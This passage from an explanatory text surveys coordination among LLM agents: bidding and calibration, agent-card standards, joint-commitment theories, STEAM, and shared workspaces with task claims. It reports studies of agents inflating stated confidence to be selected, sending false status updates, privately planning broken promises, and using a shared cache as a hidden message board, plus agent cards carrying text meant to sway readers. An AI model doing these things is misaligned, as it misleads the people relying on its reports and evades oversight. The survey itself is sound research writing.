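Here *p* is the stated chance of success, *c* the cost of the tokens and *f* a $2 penalty for failure. If an attempt costs 10 cents, a model that succeeds 80.6% of the time should bid $0.61. The formula gives $1.32 at GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63.2% and $0.26 at Gemini's 92.9%. A model won a task if its price was below a limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. Gemini won 85% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5%, although both had solved 80.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 earned less than one cent per task, but would have earned 38 cents with perfect knowledge of its own abilities.

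The errors are larger on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let models inspect the code before forecasting whether they would succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast was a 99% chance of success, but it succeeded 22% of the time. Its confidence was higher than on the MarketBench tasks, which it mostly solved.

More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found similar overconfidence on tasks that models carry out by typing commands, though less in the best model. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A manager comparing those bids would have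 seen a tie and probably chosen the small model because it is cheaper.

An auction makes such errors worse because the highest bidder is often the agent that overestimates itself most, which economists call the winner's curse. *Agora* shows the effect on five benchmarks. In the last column, the software corrected each bid before comparing it with the others, based on how often the model had been right on similar tasks when it stated that level of confidence.

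| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific code (SciCode) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about papers (SPIQA) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVision) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

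The auction did worse than one model working alone on four of the five tasks when it used raw confidence. Correcting the confidence made it better than the single model on all five, though only barely on scientific code, which differed from the tasks used for the correction.

Correction works best when a model's bias is constant. If a model always overestimates its chance of success by 20 points, the software can subtract 20, but it can't do much if the model gives the same forecasts for tasks it will solve and tasks it won't. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well models distinguish these tasks by the chance that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 50%, and the three models scored 53% to 64% before starting work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also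 found that most models did better than chance, and that newer and larger models were generally no better than others. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the main weakness was in the forecasts.

It is also unclear whether bidding beats letting one model assign the work. Fradkin and Krishnan had six models bid for 50 repairs, and a different model tried again if the first failed. The team solved 29, against 24 for GPT-5.2 alone, but used a third more tokens. When a single call to GPT-5.2-pro assigned the tasks instead, the team solved 27. A rerun of the bidding version solved only 23, and telling each bidder its own track record raised that to 28. None of these differences is reliable, because the same bidding setup scored both 29 and 23. The results suggest, though, that much of the gain came from having several different models,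 regardless of who assigned the work.

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) went further and stopped asking the language model for its bid. They gave each agent a small separate network that learns what to bid from past profits and losses. Each agent buys the unfinished work from the one before, does its step and sells the result on. They report higher success than with a central controller. However, the scheme needs competitors that are similar but not identical. An agent without rivals can buy the work for almost nothing, which leaves the agents before it unpaid, while exact copies bid against one another until no profit is left.

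Agents that run the same model and have read the same files gain little from bidding, because their bids give a manager no basis for choosing between them. Bidding helps when agents differ in their model, their tools or what they have read. On the benchmark of questions about papers, one of the two models in *Agora* was much better at finding the right passage, and the other was somewhat better at reasoning about it. The auction sent 81% of the searches to the first model, and this benchmark showed the largest gain.

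### Whether bids are honest

An agent can exaggerate its chances of success even when it knows them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents how confident they were in a finished piece of work, then asked again after telling them that the most confident would be selected and rewarded. Stated confidence was 22 percentage points higher than after a neutral second request, and 96% of the agents that could cross the cutoff for selection by exaggerating did so.

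Penalizing wrong forecasts only partly stops agents from overstating their confidence. A standard penalty grows with the square of the error, so overstating confidence by *d* adds *ηd*² to the average penalty, where *η* is the penalty's weight. If an agent must overstate its confidence by *d* to be selected, and selection is worth *b*, it gains by lying whenever *b* > *ηd*². With *η* = 1 and *b* = 0.04, it gains from any exaggeration below 20 points that gets it selected. In the experiment, such a penalty cut the overstatement to 7 points, but half the agents still crossed the cutoff.

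Payment rules that also cancelled the benefit of being selected nearly removed the distortion, at least when agents had a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each answer. Such a rule requires the platform to know what selection is worth to each agent, which is realistic inside one company but much less so when outside firms own the agents. Agents may also misreport when they have nothing to gain from it. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), some agents misreported their preferences even under top trading cycles, a matching procedure in which honesty is always the best strategy.

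When all the agents serve one user, their builder can avoid most of this by not rewarding them for winning tasks. Inaccurate bids are the bigger problem for such a team.

### Agent cards and what they leave out

Current standards for agents from different makers cover only part of what the Contract Net does. In Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and later contributed to a project under the Linux Foundation, each agent publishes a machine-readable file called an agent card. According to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), the card lists the agent's skills, each with a name, a free-text description, optional tags and sample requests. Other agents can find the card on the open web, in a central registry or in a private catalog, as *Agent Communications toward Agentic AI at Edge* (2025) explains. According to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), the client agent then picks a card and sends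 a message with its request, a task record tracks progress, and the results come back as "artifacts".

In Smith's terms this is a directed award, a shortcut for managers that already know which node they want. It skips the announcement and the bids, and the chosen contractor may refuse. The card takes the place of a bid, but someone wrote it before the task existed. A's card might list file readers among its skills, but it would not show that A read this bank's format ten minutes ago, which is the information that bidding is meant to bring out.

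A2A also does not check whether a card is true. Version 1.0.0, from January 2026, introduced signed cards, according to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025). A signature proves who published the card, but *We Have All the Cards* warns that a correctly signed card can still exaggerate the agent's abilities or contain text meant to sway the agent that reads it. *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) points out that Smith's protocol also left nodes' claims unchecked. His nodes, however, had no incentive to misreport their sensors.

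These standards also set no limit on what a contractor may spend. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. They propose that each contract state a budget, a time limit and a test of success, and that the budgets a contractor gives its subcontractors total no more than its own. The software then ends a runaway task when the money runs out, so a supervisor doesn't have to spot it in time.

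### Fixed messages or plain language

Smith's protocol fixed the parts of each message but not the vocabulary. For every new kind of problem, someone had to work out which terms the nodes needed, which Smith called a difficult task. Language model agents don't need such a vocabulary because they can read a description of almost any task, ask about what is unclear and make an offer with conditions that no designer foresaw. For this reason, Bădică and colleagues credit natural language with unprecedented flexibility. On this view, agents needed fixed message types only because earlier programs couldn't understand natural language.

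Plain language often leaves unclear what a message commits its sender to. If B writes that it could do the calculator, A may take the task as settled while C waits for a decision. In the Contract Net, the message type determines the commitment. A bid commits the bidder if the manager accepts it, and nobody starts before the award. The Agent Communication Protocol from IBM Research also uses message types, such as propose, accept, reject and counter. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) traces them to FIPA-ACL, an older formal language for agents.

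The drift in meaning that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn of can also build up over several rounds, even when no step contains an obvious error. The mix-up between cents and euros in the bills project could start this way if C asks for "amounts in cents", A reports that "the amounts are ready", and B assumes euros.

*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared free messages with more structured ones in a supply-chain game, where each agent orders stock from the next. In the free version, agents shared their orders and explained them however they liked. In the structured version, they also stated how their order would change if conditions changed, and the software combined these statements into shared targets. Total cost was $7,300 with free messages and $4,251 with structured ones. The experiment used an old, small model (Claude 3 Haiku) and only three to five runs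 per setup. The structured messages also contained information that the free ones lacked, so the gain may not come from structure alone.

The statements in that experiment were in plain language, and they worked better than numbers. So a team can fix the type of each message and leave the contents free. Smith similarly let a manager and its contractor switch to a private language once they were working together. Fixed types also help a supervisor, because software can list every award and flag tasks without an owner, so nobody has to read the whole conversation to find out who agreed to do what.

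## Joint plans and the duties of teammates

Suppose A has won the contract for the file reader, and B is writing the calculator that will use its output. Halfway through, A learns that the bank has stopped offering the file. A sensibly stops work, but B keeps writing a calculator for data that will never arrive. The Contract Net requires A to report to C, which awarded the task, but not to B, because B has a separate contract.

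Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy, whose drivers are a team because they have decided to travel somewhere together. Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and follow the same signs without being a team. If a driver in a convoy turns off without telling the others, they are left looking for a missing car. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes write in *On Acting Together* (1990) that a team must "be aware of and care about the status of the group effort".

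### Joint persistent goals

The theory turns this idea into a definition, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), sets out. Let *p* stand for the finished team task and *q* for the reason to do it. In the bills project, *p* is a working program and *q* is that the user still wants one. A team has a joint persistent goal to achieve *p* if three conditions hold:

1. All members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
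2. All members mutually know that they want *p* to become true.
3. All members mutually believe that each of them holds *p* as a weak achievement goal, and this lasts until they mutually know that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant (because *q* is false).

A mutual belief is one that everybody holds, that everybody believes everybody holds, and so on without end. A member holds *p* as a weak achievement goal in two cases. In the normal case, it believes that *p* is still false and wants it to become true. In the other, it has privately discovered that *p* is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and has committed itself to making this discovery a mutual belief.

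The duty to tell comes from the second situation. When A finds that the file is gone, it no longer has to finish the program, but it must tell B and C. The goal has to be "weak" because otherwise each member would have to keep pursuing *p* until the whole team gave up, even after finding that *p* was impossible.

Members make the commitment by request and confirmation. One agent proposes *p*, each of the others confirms or refuses, and a single refusal blocks the joint goal. An agent that has made or confirmed the request must tell the others if it learns that the task is pointless, even before everyone has answered.

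### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal creates duties for the end of a task but few for the work before it. In the mix-up between cents and euros, the goal has not been achieved or become impossible or irrelevant, so A has no duty to tell B which unit its reader uses.

SharedPlans, a theory that Barbara Grosz developed with Candace Sidner and later Sarit Kraus, gives A a reason to speak up. In Tambe's summary, a group has a full SharedPlan if its members mutually believe that each intends the group to do the task, and they agree on a set of steps, called a recipe. For each step, some member or subgroup must have a complete plan, and the others must believe that it can carry out the step and intend that it succeed. They don't need to know how, so B can rely on the reader without learning how A parses dates.

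Groups rarely have a full SharedPlan, so the theory also describes partial ones, in which the recipe may have gaps, a step may have no owner, or members may not yet have told one another what they are doing. In SharedPlans, an agent can intend to do something itself, and it can also intend *that* a teammate succeed. The second kind of intention moves the group toward a full plan. If a step has no owner, members who intend that someone do it will volunteer or persuade others. If A intends that B's calculator work and realizes B needs to know about the cents, A tells B.

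The drawback is that each agent has to do a lot of reasoning to work out from general principles which facts would help which teammate. The joint persistent goal needs no such reasoning, because the duty to report applies whenever a task ends.

### From theory to working systems

Nicholas Jennings based coordination on commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to do something. Jennings used "convention" to mean a rule for monitoring pledges as circumstances change, including when to reconsider one and whom to tell. Jennings's GRATE\* system applied these ideas to managing electricity transport with a team of three agents. The agents committed separately to a goal and to a plan for reaching it, because the team needs a new plan if only the plan fails but should stop if the goal has become pointless.

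Partial global planning, by Edmund Durfee and Victor Lesser, requires less agreement. Each agent plans its own work and sends the others a summary of the main steps. It uses the summaries it receives to build a partial picture of what the group is doing, and adjusts its own plan. If A and B both list "test the reader", one of them can drop the step. If B can't start testing until A has finished, A can do that work sooner. The agents can act before their pictures match, using incomplete or outdated information. Keith Decker and Lesser later generalized the method by giving agents separate mechanisms for different dependencies, such as one step duplicating another, having to come before it, or making it easier.

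Tambe's system, STEAM, builds on joint intentions and borrows from SharedPlans. It grew out of failures with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The first pilots followed coordination plans that programmers had written for particular situations, but in demonstrations in 1995 and 1996 they kept meeting situations the plans didn't cover. In one case, the commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

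STEAM marks some plans as team plans. A pilot must normally establish a joint commitment before it starts one. To end one, it must update the "team state", its own copy of what the team mutually believes. For the crashed scout, this works as follows:

1. Before the scout leaves, the team leader broadcasts a request to commit to the plan "wait while battle position scouted". The other pilots confirm in turn, and the plan starts once all have done so.
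2. The scout crashes. It can't report its own failure, so the duty to tell is no help, and the other pilots have to infer from the destroyed helicopter that nobody is scouting.
3. The designer has specified that this plan needs both the scouting and the waiting. Each pilot therefore concludes that the plan has become impossible.
4. The team forms a new joint commitment, to repair the plan. Each pilot looks for a teammate or subteam that is able to scout and whose present duties the team can spare.
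5. If there is a suitable candidate, it announces that it is taking over and drops its conflicting duties. If not, the team commits to a last plan called "complete failure", and the company returns to base together.

In Tambe's crash case, no repair was possible, so the company flew home, which was still better than waiting forever. Repair worked on a mission whose orders had not named a scout. A subteam with the right abilities volunteered for the role, and the mission continued.

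### When a message is worth sending

A team that announced the end of every small step would exchange a great many messages. In STEAM, an agent that learns of a fact sends it only if

$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c$$

Here *τ* is the probability that the fact is not yet common knowledge, *C*ₘₜ is the cost to the team if members end the plan at different times, and *C*_c is the cost of the message. Pilots flying in good visibility don't announce that they have reached a point on the route, because the others can see this and little depends on it. They do announce an enemy tank, even though the others have probably seen it too, because the consequences of being wrong are serious.

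STEAM used only rough values (low, medium and high), but the rule can be applied to the bills project with numbers. If there is a 10% chance that B hasn't heard about the missing file, and B would then waste an hour, staying silent wastes six minutes on average, far more than it takes to send a message. An extended version of the rule also allows for uncertainty about whether the plan has failed, and for the nuisance of a false alarm. In doubtful cases, the agent can report a threat to the plan instead of calling it off.

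The rule depends only on what teammates know, but a person supervising the pilots from outside may need to hear about things that every pilot can see.

### What the evaluations measured

Tambe tested STEAM on three kinds of team: attack helicopters (up to eight), transport helicopters with escorts (up to 16) and simulated soccer players (11). The helicopter teams took part in about ten military exercises, and expert human pilots reviewed them favorably. In test runs, the attack helicopters avoided almost all the earlier failures.

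Tambe compared teams that followed the cost rule with "cautious" teams that always sent a message and "reckless" teams that sent one only when a great deal was at stake. The cautious teams sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages as the teams using the rule, and the simulation couldn't run them in real time with more than six or seven agents. Both the cautious teams and those using the rule completed all six variations of the attack mission. The reckless teams failed, in the first variation because they got stuck on the way to the battle position.

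Tambe also measured how much of the system carried over to new tasks. STEAM's teamwork knowledge consisted of 283 rules, in addition to well over a thousand about helicopters and tactics. All 283 worked for the transport teams without additions, but the soccer team could use only 110. The evaluation didn't compare success rates with the older pilots over many matched missions, so it is better evidence of reuse and message traffic than of how much more often teams succeed.

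### Two objections

The definition of a joint persistent goal depends on mutual belief, which agents can't establish over an unreliable channel. Suppose any message may get lost, and A tells B that the bank's file is gone. A can't be sure B knows until B replies. B can't be sure the reply arrived until A confirms it, and A then needs B to acknowledge the confirmation. However many messages they exchange, the last one may have failed. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses analyzed this problem in 1990, and Tambe admits that STEAM doesn't solve it. In practice, agents can act without full mutual belief, which is usually good enough for a team that can recover from an occasional mistake. STEAM's leader repeats its request if replies don't arrive in time, and pilots treat a fact as shared once they have broadcast it.

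The complaint that designers had to write the rules by hand for each domain is harder to answer. STEAM was meant to solve this, and the transport teams show that it partly did. But a designer still had to specify what would make each plan impossible, which roles it needed, how to recognize that a teammate had failed and how heavily to penalize sending a message. In soccer, players couldn't reliably tell when a teammate had botched a pass, so the rules for repairing a plan had little information to use. *Toward Team-Oriented Programming*, from a later project by Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues, still called it extremely difficult to develop robust and flexible teams.

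Language models can work out some dependencies that a designer would otherwise have to declare. For example, a model can recognize that a missing bank file matters to the calculator. But an agent may understand why a teammate needs information and still not share it.

### Whether language model agents tell others

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested something close to the duty to tell, with one assistant in a workplace chat. The assistant promises Alice to book a room once the agenda is final. Alice lets a colleague decide about the booking, and the colleague cancels it. The assistant should then drop the task and tell Alice. Without instructions to do so, the six models informed the person in Alice's position in 0% to 19% of runs. When the prompt stated the duty, they did so in 16% to 88% of runs. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 0% to 88%, but the small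 Qwen3.5-9B rose only from 4% to 16%.

The smaller models also lost track of promises. When Alice herself canceled, Qwen3.5-9B still booked the room in 69% of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation, and the longer prompt didn't help. When Wei and colleagues had the assistants keep a written ledger of their promises, the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises canceled by Alice or her delegate fell from 67% to 6%. However, the models often recorded cancellations by someone who had no right to cancel. GPT-6 Luna did best with both the ledger and a rule about who may cancel, handling 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the rule alone. STEAM similarly combined a record of what the team believed with restrictions on changing it.

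The people in this experiment followed a script, and there was only one assistant. Tests of coding agents in pairs come closer to teamwork.

### Coding agents in pairs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) set 652 tasks in which two agents each had a different feature to add to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies of the code and couldn't see each other's copy, but they could send messages at any time. *CooperBench* then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. GPT-5 completed 48% of the tasks when one agent did both features and 28% when two agents shared them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47% to 26%.

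The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, which reduced the number of places where their edits collided. But it didn't raise the success rate, which for GPT-5 was 27.9% with or without messages. The agents mostly discussed where to edit rather than what the code should do. In one case, they exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, about adding two options to the same function. One agent reported the wrong default value for an option, and the other never corrected it.

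Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent hears its partner's plan, then works as if the partner's code won't exist |
| Broken or uncheckable commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100–104 and reports it done, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
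| Failed communication | 26% | An agent asks which of two approaches its partner prefers and gets no answer |

The middle row corresponds most directly to the duties in the classical theories, but these agents had been instructed to behave this way. Khatua and colleagues revised the prompt repeatedly in response to failures. Agents frequently ignored milder wording, and the final version ordered them to share their plans early, give exact line numbers and send a status update before stopping. The orders improved compliance, but agents could still send false status updates, which their partners had no way to check.

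Agents can also break promises for other reasons. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise something their tools can't do. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents played repeated games in which they could gain by breaking their word. They planned privately before announcing a move publicly, and in the games with the most deception, over 90% of the broken announcements had been planned in private. Agents on one team have less reason to deceive each other, and the CooperBench failures look more like carelessness than strategy.

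### Messages that arrive but don't help

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran a similar test with newer models. Their agents serve different users, who may not know about each other. In "complementary" tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together. In "contradictory" tasks, both agents need to change the same code in ways that clash, although a solution that satisfies both users exists. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks:

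| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both tasks | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, with messages and the text of both tasks | 56% | 83% |

Knowing about the partner made no statistically significant difference, and a message channel added little. Six combinations of open-weight models and agent software showed the same broad pattern, though messages gave them small, consistent gains.

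The agents failed partly because they read messages late or not at all. In the message logs, they usually discussed the right piece of code, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59% of the contradictory conversations. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. By then, an agent might already have built something incompatible. A duty to send messages therefore does little good unless teammates also have a duty to read them. CooperBench avoided this problem by inserting each message into the recipient's next prompt, yet the pairs still did badly, so timely delivery isn't enough either.

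Even agents that tried to keep an agreement sometimes failed. In some runs, each left the merging to the other. In others, both avoided the contested code. The agents that knew both tasks did much better, and in 85% of their contradictory conversations they settled who owned the contested code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Ownership may not explain the whole difference, since agents may agree on an owner more readily when the task is easier. In 15% of conversations, one agent did everything and the other withdrew, which settles the conflict but ends the division of labor.

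Khatua and colleagues recommend promises that a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a function, and a joint test before anyone declares the work finished. Software can enforce parts of this, for example by keeping a task open while messages remain unread. STEAM's rules made updating the team part of ending a plan. A model that is only prompted to update its team may fail to do so. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, when its prompt spelled out the duty, left Alice uninformed in 12% of runs.

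## Coordinating through a shared workspace

The coding agents that worked in pairs left messages unread, or read them and still built incompatible code. They might need fewer messages if each could see the other's unfinished work. If A saves its partly written file reader in a shared folder, B can see that the amounts are in cents without being told.

Hearsay-II, a program from the 1970s that recognized spoken sentences, worked on this principle. Victor Lesser and others at Carnegie Mellon University built it from specialist modules around a shared store called the blackboard. For example, one module proposed words from the syllables on the blackboard, and another predicted which words could come next. A module became a candidate to run when the blackboard's contents met its condition, such as the appearance of a new word, and no module sent work to another. If there were several candidates,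 a scheduler first ran the one it estimated would help most.

The blackboard determined when each module could work and on what. But the builders had already decided what each module was good at, and the scheduler chose among the modules, so the system was far from role-free. Copies of one language model have the same abilities, so telling each to act when it can contribute doesn't determine which of A, B and C should work on the file reader.

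### Traces and thresholds

In 1959 the zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for the way termites build without a scheduler. A termite drops a scented pellet of soil, the scent makes other termites more likely to drop their pellets in the same place, and a pillar grows. *Stigmergy* (Heylighen, Busseniers and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as coordination in which the traces of actions in a shared medium prompt complementary actions, without supervision or direct communication. One of its examples is Wikipedia, where a gap in an article prompts some reader to fill it.

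In 1996 Eric Bonabeau, Guy Theraulaz and Jean-Louis Deneubourg analyzed a simple rule for which insect takes up which task. The probability that an individual starts a task is

$$P = \frac{s^n}{s^n + t^n}$$

Here *s* is the stimulus, or the strength of the signs that the task needs doing (such as the smell of hungry larvae), *t* is the individual's threshold, and *n* sets how sharply the probability of starting the task rises near the threshold. If *n* = 2 and *s* = 5, an individual with a threshold of 2 starts the task with probability 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, while one with a threshold of 20 starts it with probability 25/(25 + 400), or 0.06.

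The first individual therefore does nearly all the feeding, and its work keeps the stimulus low, so the second seldom joins in. If the first dies, hungry larvae accumulate, and once the stimulus reaches 20, the second responds half the time. Edward Wilson observed something similar in ants in 1984. When he removed most of the small workers that normally tended the brood, the large ones took over.

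The fixed-threshold model assumes that individuals already differ. In a later version, each individual's threshold for a task falls when it does the task and rises when it doesn't. Suppose two identical ants start with a threshold of 10, the stimulus stays at 10, and thresholds move by 2 each turn. Each ant first responds with probability 0.5. If one ant does the task four turns in a row while the other does something else, their thresholds become 2 and 18 and their probabilities become 0.96 and 0.24, so the first ant has become a specialist by chance. Like the driverless cars that watch each other at an intersection, the ants amplify a small difference, and they don't need identifiers to do it.

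A language model's parameters don't change while it works, so an agent can't become more inclined to a task in quite this way, but the contents of its context window do change. Once A has read the bank's file format, the next repair to the reader takes A fewer steps than it would take B. That advantage lasts only as long as the session. Carlini's compiler agents began each session in a fresh container with no memory of the last one, and relearned the project from progress notes that all of them could read. Such notes preserve what one agent has learned but share it with all the others, so that agent is no longer a specialist.

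The threshold rule also allows duplicate work. If three agents all have a threshold of 2 and see a stimulus of 5 at the same moment, all three start the task 64% of the time. Ants lose little when three of them feed the same larva, but three agents that write the same file reader waste two thirds of their effort, so software teams also claim tasks explicitly.

### Whether agents look at what others left

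Claims and traces are useful only to agents that read them. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested this with agents that didn't know other agents were present. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store for intermediate results, which the prompt described as part of the agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one problem. In one run, the first agent had to add the digits of 861298 (which gives 34) and the second the digits of 659838 (which gives 39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1326, although neither had the other's number.

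The pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 in a version a second researcher built independently. When each agent had a private store with the same commands, no pair succeeded. Typically, both agents listed the store, found it empty, saved their own half, listed it again and noticed the missing value.

That second look depended on one sentence in the prompt, which told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents still looked at the start, but there were no entries to read yet. Some models never saved an intermediate result. When another agent's entry was visible, though, at least one agent read it in 493 of 501 runs. The coding agents in pairs also checked too rarely, but for a shared store, a short instruction fixed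 this.

The tasks made this fairly easy, because they named the missing value and the partner saved it under that name. A shared name can also cause trouble. The other two agents in the same run had separate problems about the eighth term of a sequence, and both saved their answers as "eighth_term", so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. The first agent read 77, judged it wrong and submitted its own 52, which it could do only because it could check the answer itself.

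Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that builders treat any shared storage as a communication channel, keep each agent's entries separate and log them. They cite a July 2026 case in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. A supervisor who reads only the official messages would miss such exchanges.

Language models can also make good use of traces meant for sharing. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) simulated four to ten robots that collect objects and carry them to a central zone. A robot that finds a dense patch may leave a marker, which fades over time. At three points in each robot's routine, such as after a delivery, its own language model chooses what to do next, for example follow a marker, return to the robot's last find or search somewhere new. The models exchange no messages. The robots with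 language models collected more than conventionally programmed ones in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena and layout. The conventional robots also used markers, but a search algorithm had tuned them for only one of the 36 combinations. The result therefore shows that a model can adapt its use of markers to new conditions, but not how much the markers contributed.

### Claiming a task

In the software version, the workspace contains a list of tasks. An agent reads the list, claims a task that nobody has, does the work, and then either marks it finished or releases it for someone else. The claim has to be atomic, which means that checking whether the task is free and taking it happen as one step that no other agent can interrupt. If they are separate steps, two agents can both pass the check:

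| Moment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the list: the reader is free | |
| 2 | | Reads the list: the reader is free |
| 3 | Writes "reader: A" | |
| 4 | | Writes "reader: B" over A's entry |
| 5 | Starts the reader | Starts the reader |

Both agents followed the rules, and the list now shows only B's name. A has no reason to look again, so the duplicate may go unnoticed until both try to save their work.

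Identical agents can use the atomic commands in ordinary operating systems to claim different identifiers. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents given the same prompt race to create numbered folders called slots. The command that creates a folder fails if the folder already exists, so only one agent can get slot 0 and the rest move on to slot 1. Tiny differences in timing therefore determine which identifier each agent gets.

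Each agent then wrote its intended approach in its slot, read the other slots, and had to change its approach if a lower-numbered slot already listed the same one. This step isn't atomic, so two agents can end up with the same approach. If the agent in slot 1 writes its approach and reads the folder before the agent in slot 0 writes, it sees no conflict. If the agent in slot 0 then writes the same approach, it finds the duplicate only in a higher-numbered slot, and the rule doesn't require either agent to change.

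Carlini's 16 agents claimed tasks with text files. To work on `if` statements, for example, an agent added `parse_if_statement.txt` to a folder of current tasks and sent it to the shared repository. The version-control program Git rejects an update from anyone who hasn't merged the latest changes, so a second agent that tried to claim the same task had to fetch the first agent's file, and then chose another task. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and deleted the claim.

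The agents had no other channel for messages and no coordinator. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three types of processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini is less satisfied. The compiler still relies on an established one for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those the established compiler produces with all its optimizations off.

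Carlini didn't run the project without claims, so it doesn't show how much duplicate work they prevented. A claim reserves only a name, so if A claims "file reader" and B claims "bank import" for the same work, Git reports no conflict and both write the same code. Claims also can't divide a task that has no separate parts, such as compiling the Linux kernel. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback, which determined what agents could claim. The quick tests also divided some labor, because each agent ran its own fixed random sample of 1% or 10% of the cases. The fixed sample let an agent recognize when its change had broken something, and together the agents covered all the files.

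A claim becomes stale when its owner stops working without releasing it. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ended every command shell on its machine, including the loop that kept it running. If an agent that stops this way holds the claim on the file reader, the others will keep avoiding the task and no one will write the reader. The problem is hard to notice in the workspace because the list still shows an owner.

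The usual remedy in distributed software is a lease, a claim that expires unless the owner renews it. Suppose A takes the reader at noon for 30 minutes. If A crashes, C can take over at 12:30. But if A is only slow, both agents will be working on the reader, and A may later overwrite C's newer version. The workspace can prevent this by numbering the claims. Once C holds claim 2, the workspace rejects anything A tries to save under claim 1.

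Software should renew the agents' claims, because Carlini found that Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests if left alone. But automatic renewal can let a stuck agent hold its claim indefinitely, so it makes sense to renew a claim only when the agent has saved some progress.

An ant trail to an exhausted food source fades because the scent evaporates and ants stop renewing it. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store that decayed in a similar way. Letters in older entries changed at random, and the software deleted each entry after about 16 rounds. The agents remembered nothing between rounds except through the store and their messages, which also decayed. Their instructions were only to explore, play, and continue their work.

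Over ten runs of 100 rounds, the agents kept records in three ways. In four runs they kept adding to a few long entries, and 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupt. In four others they wrote new entries each round and read them in the next, which cut corruption to between 5% and 18%. In the last two, they created 824 and 1,690 entries with descriptive names and often never opened them again. The names didn't decay, so the list of names served as the memory. Names and phrases the agents invented outlasted the entries where they first appeared. Jones and Hauert also report that the agents allocated roles among themselves, but the experiment had no task to score, so it can't show whether this or any of the record-keeping was useful.

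### Gains from sharing discoveries

A shared workspace can help a team even when nobody divides the work. Suppose a task has two steps, the second builds on the first, and agents A and B both attempt the whole task. A would need one hour for the first step and five for the second, while B would need five for the first and one for the second. Working separately, each takes six hours. If they share results, A finishes the first step in one hour and B uses that result to finish the second in another hour, so the task takes two hours.

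Park and colleagues write this comparison in general form. Let *X*ᵢⱼ be the time that agent *i* would need to find improvement *j*. Then

$$T_{\text{separate}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij}, \qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

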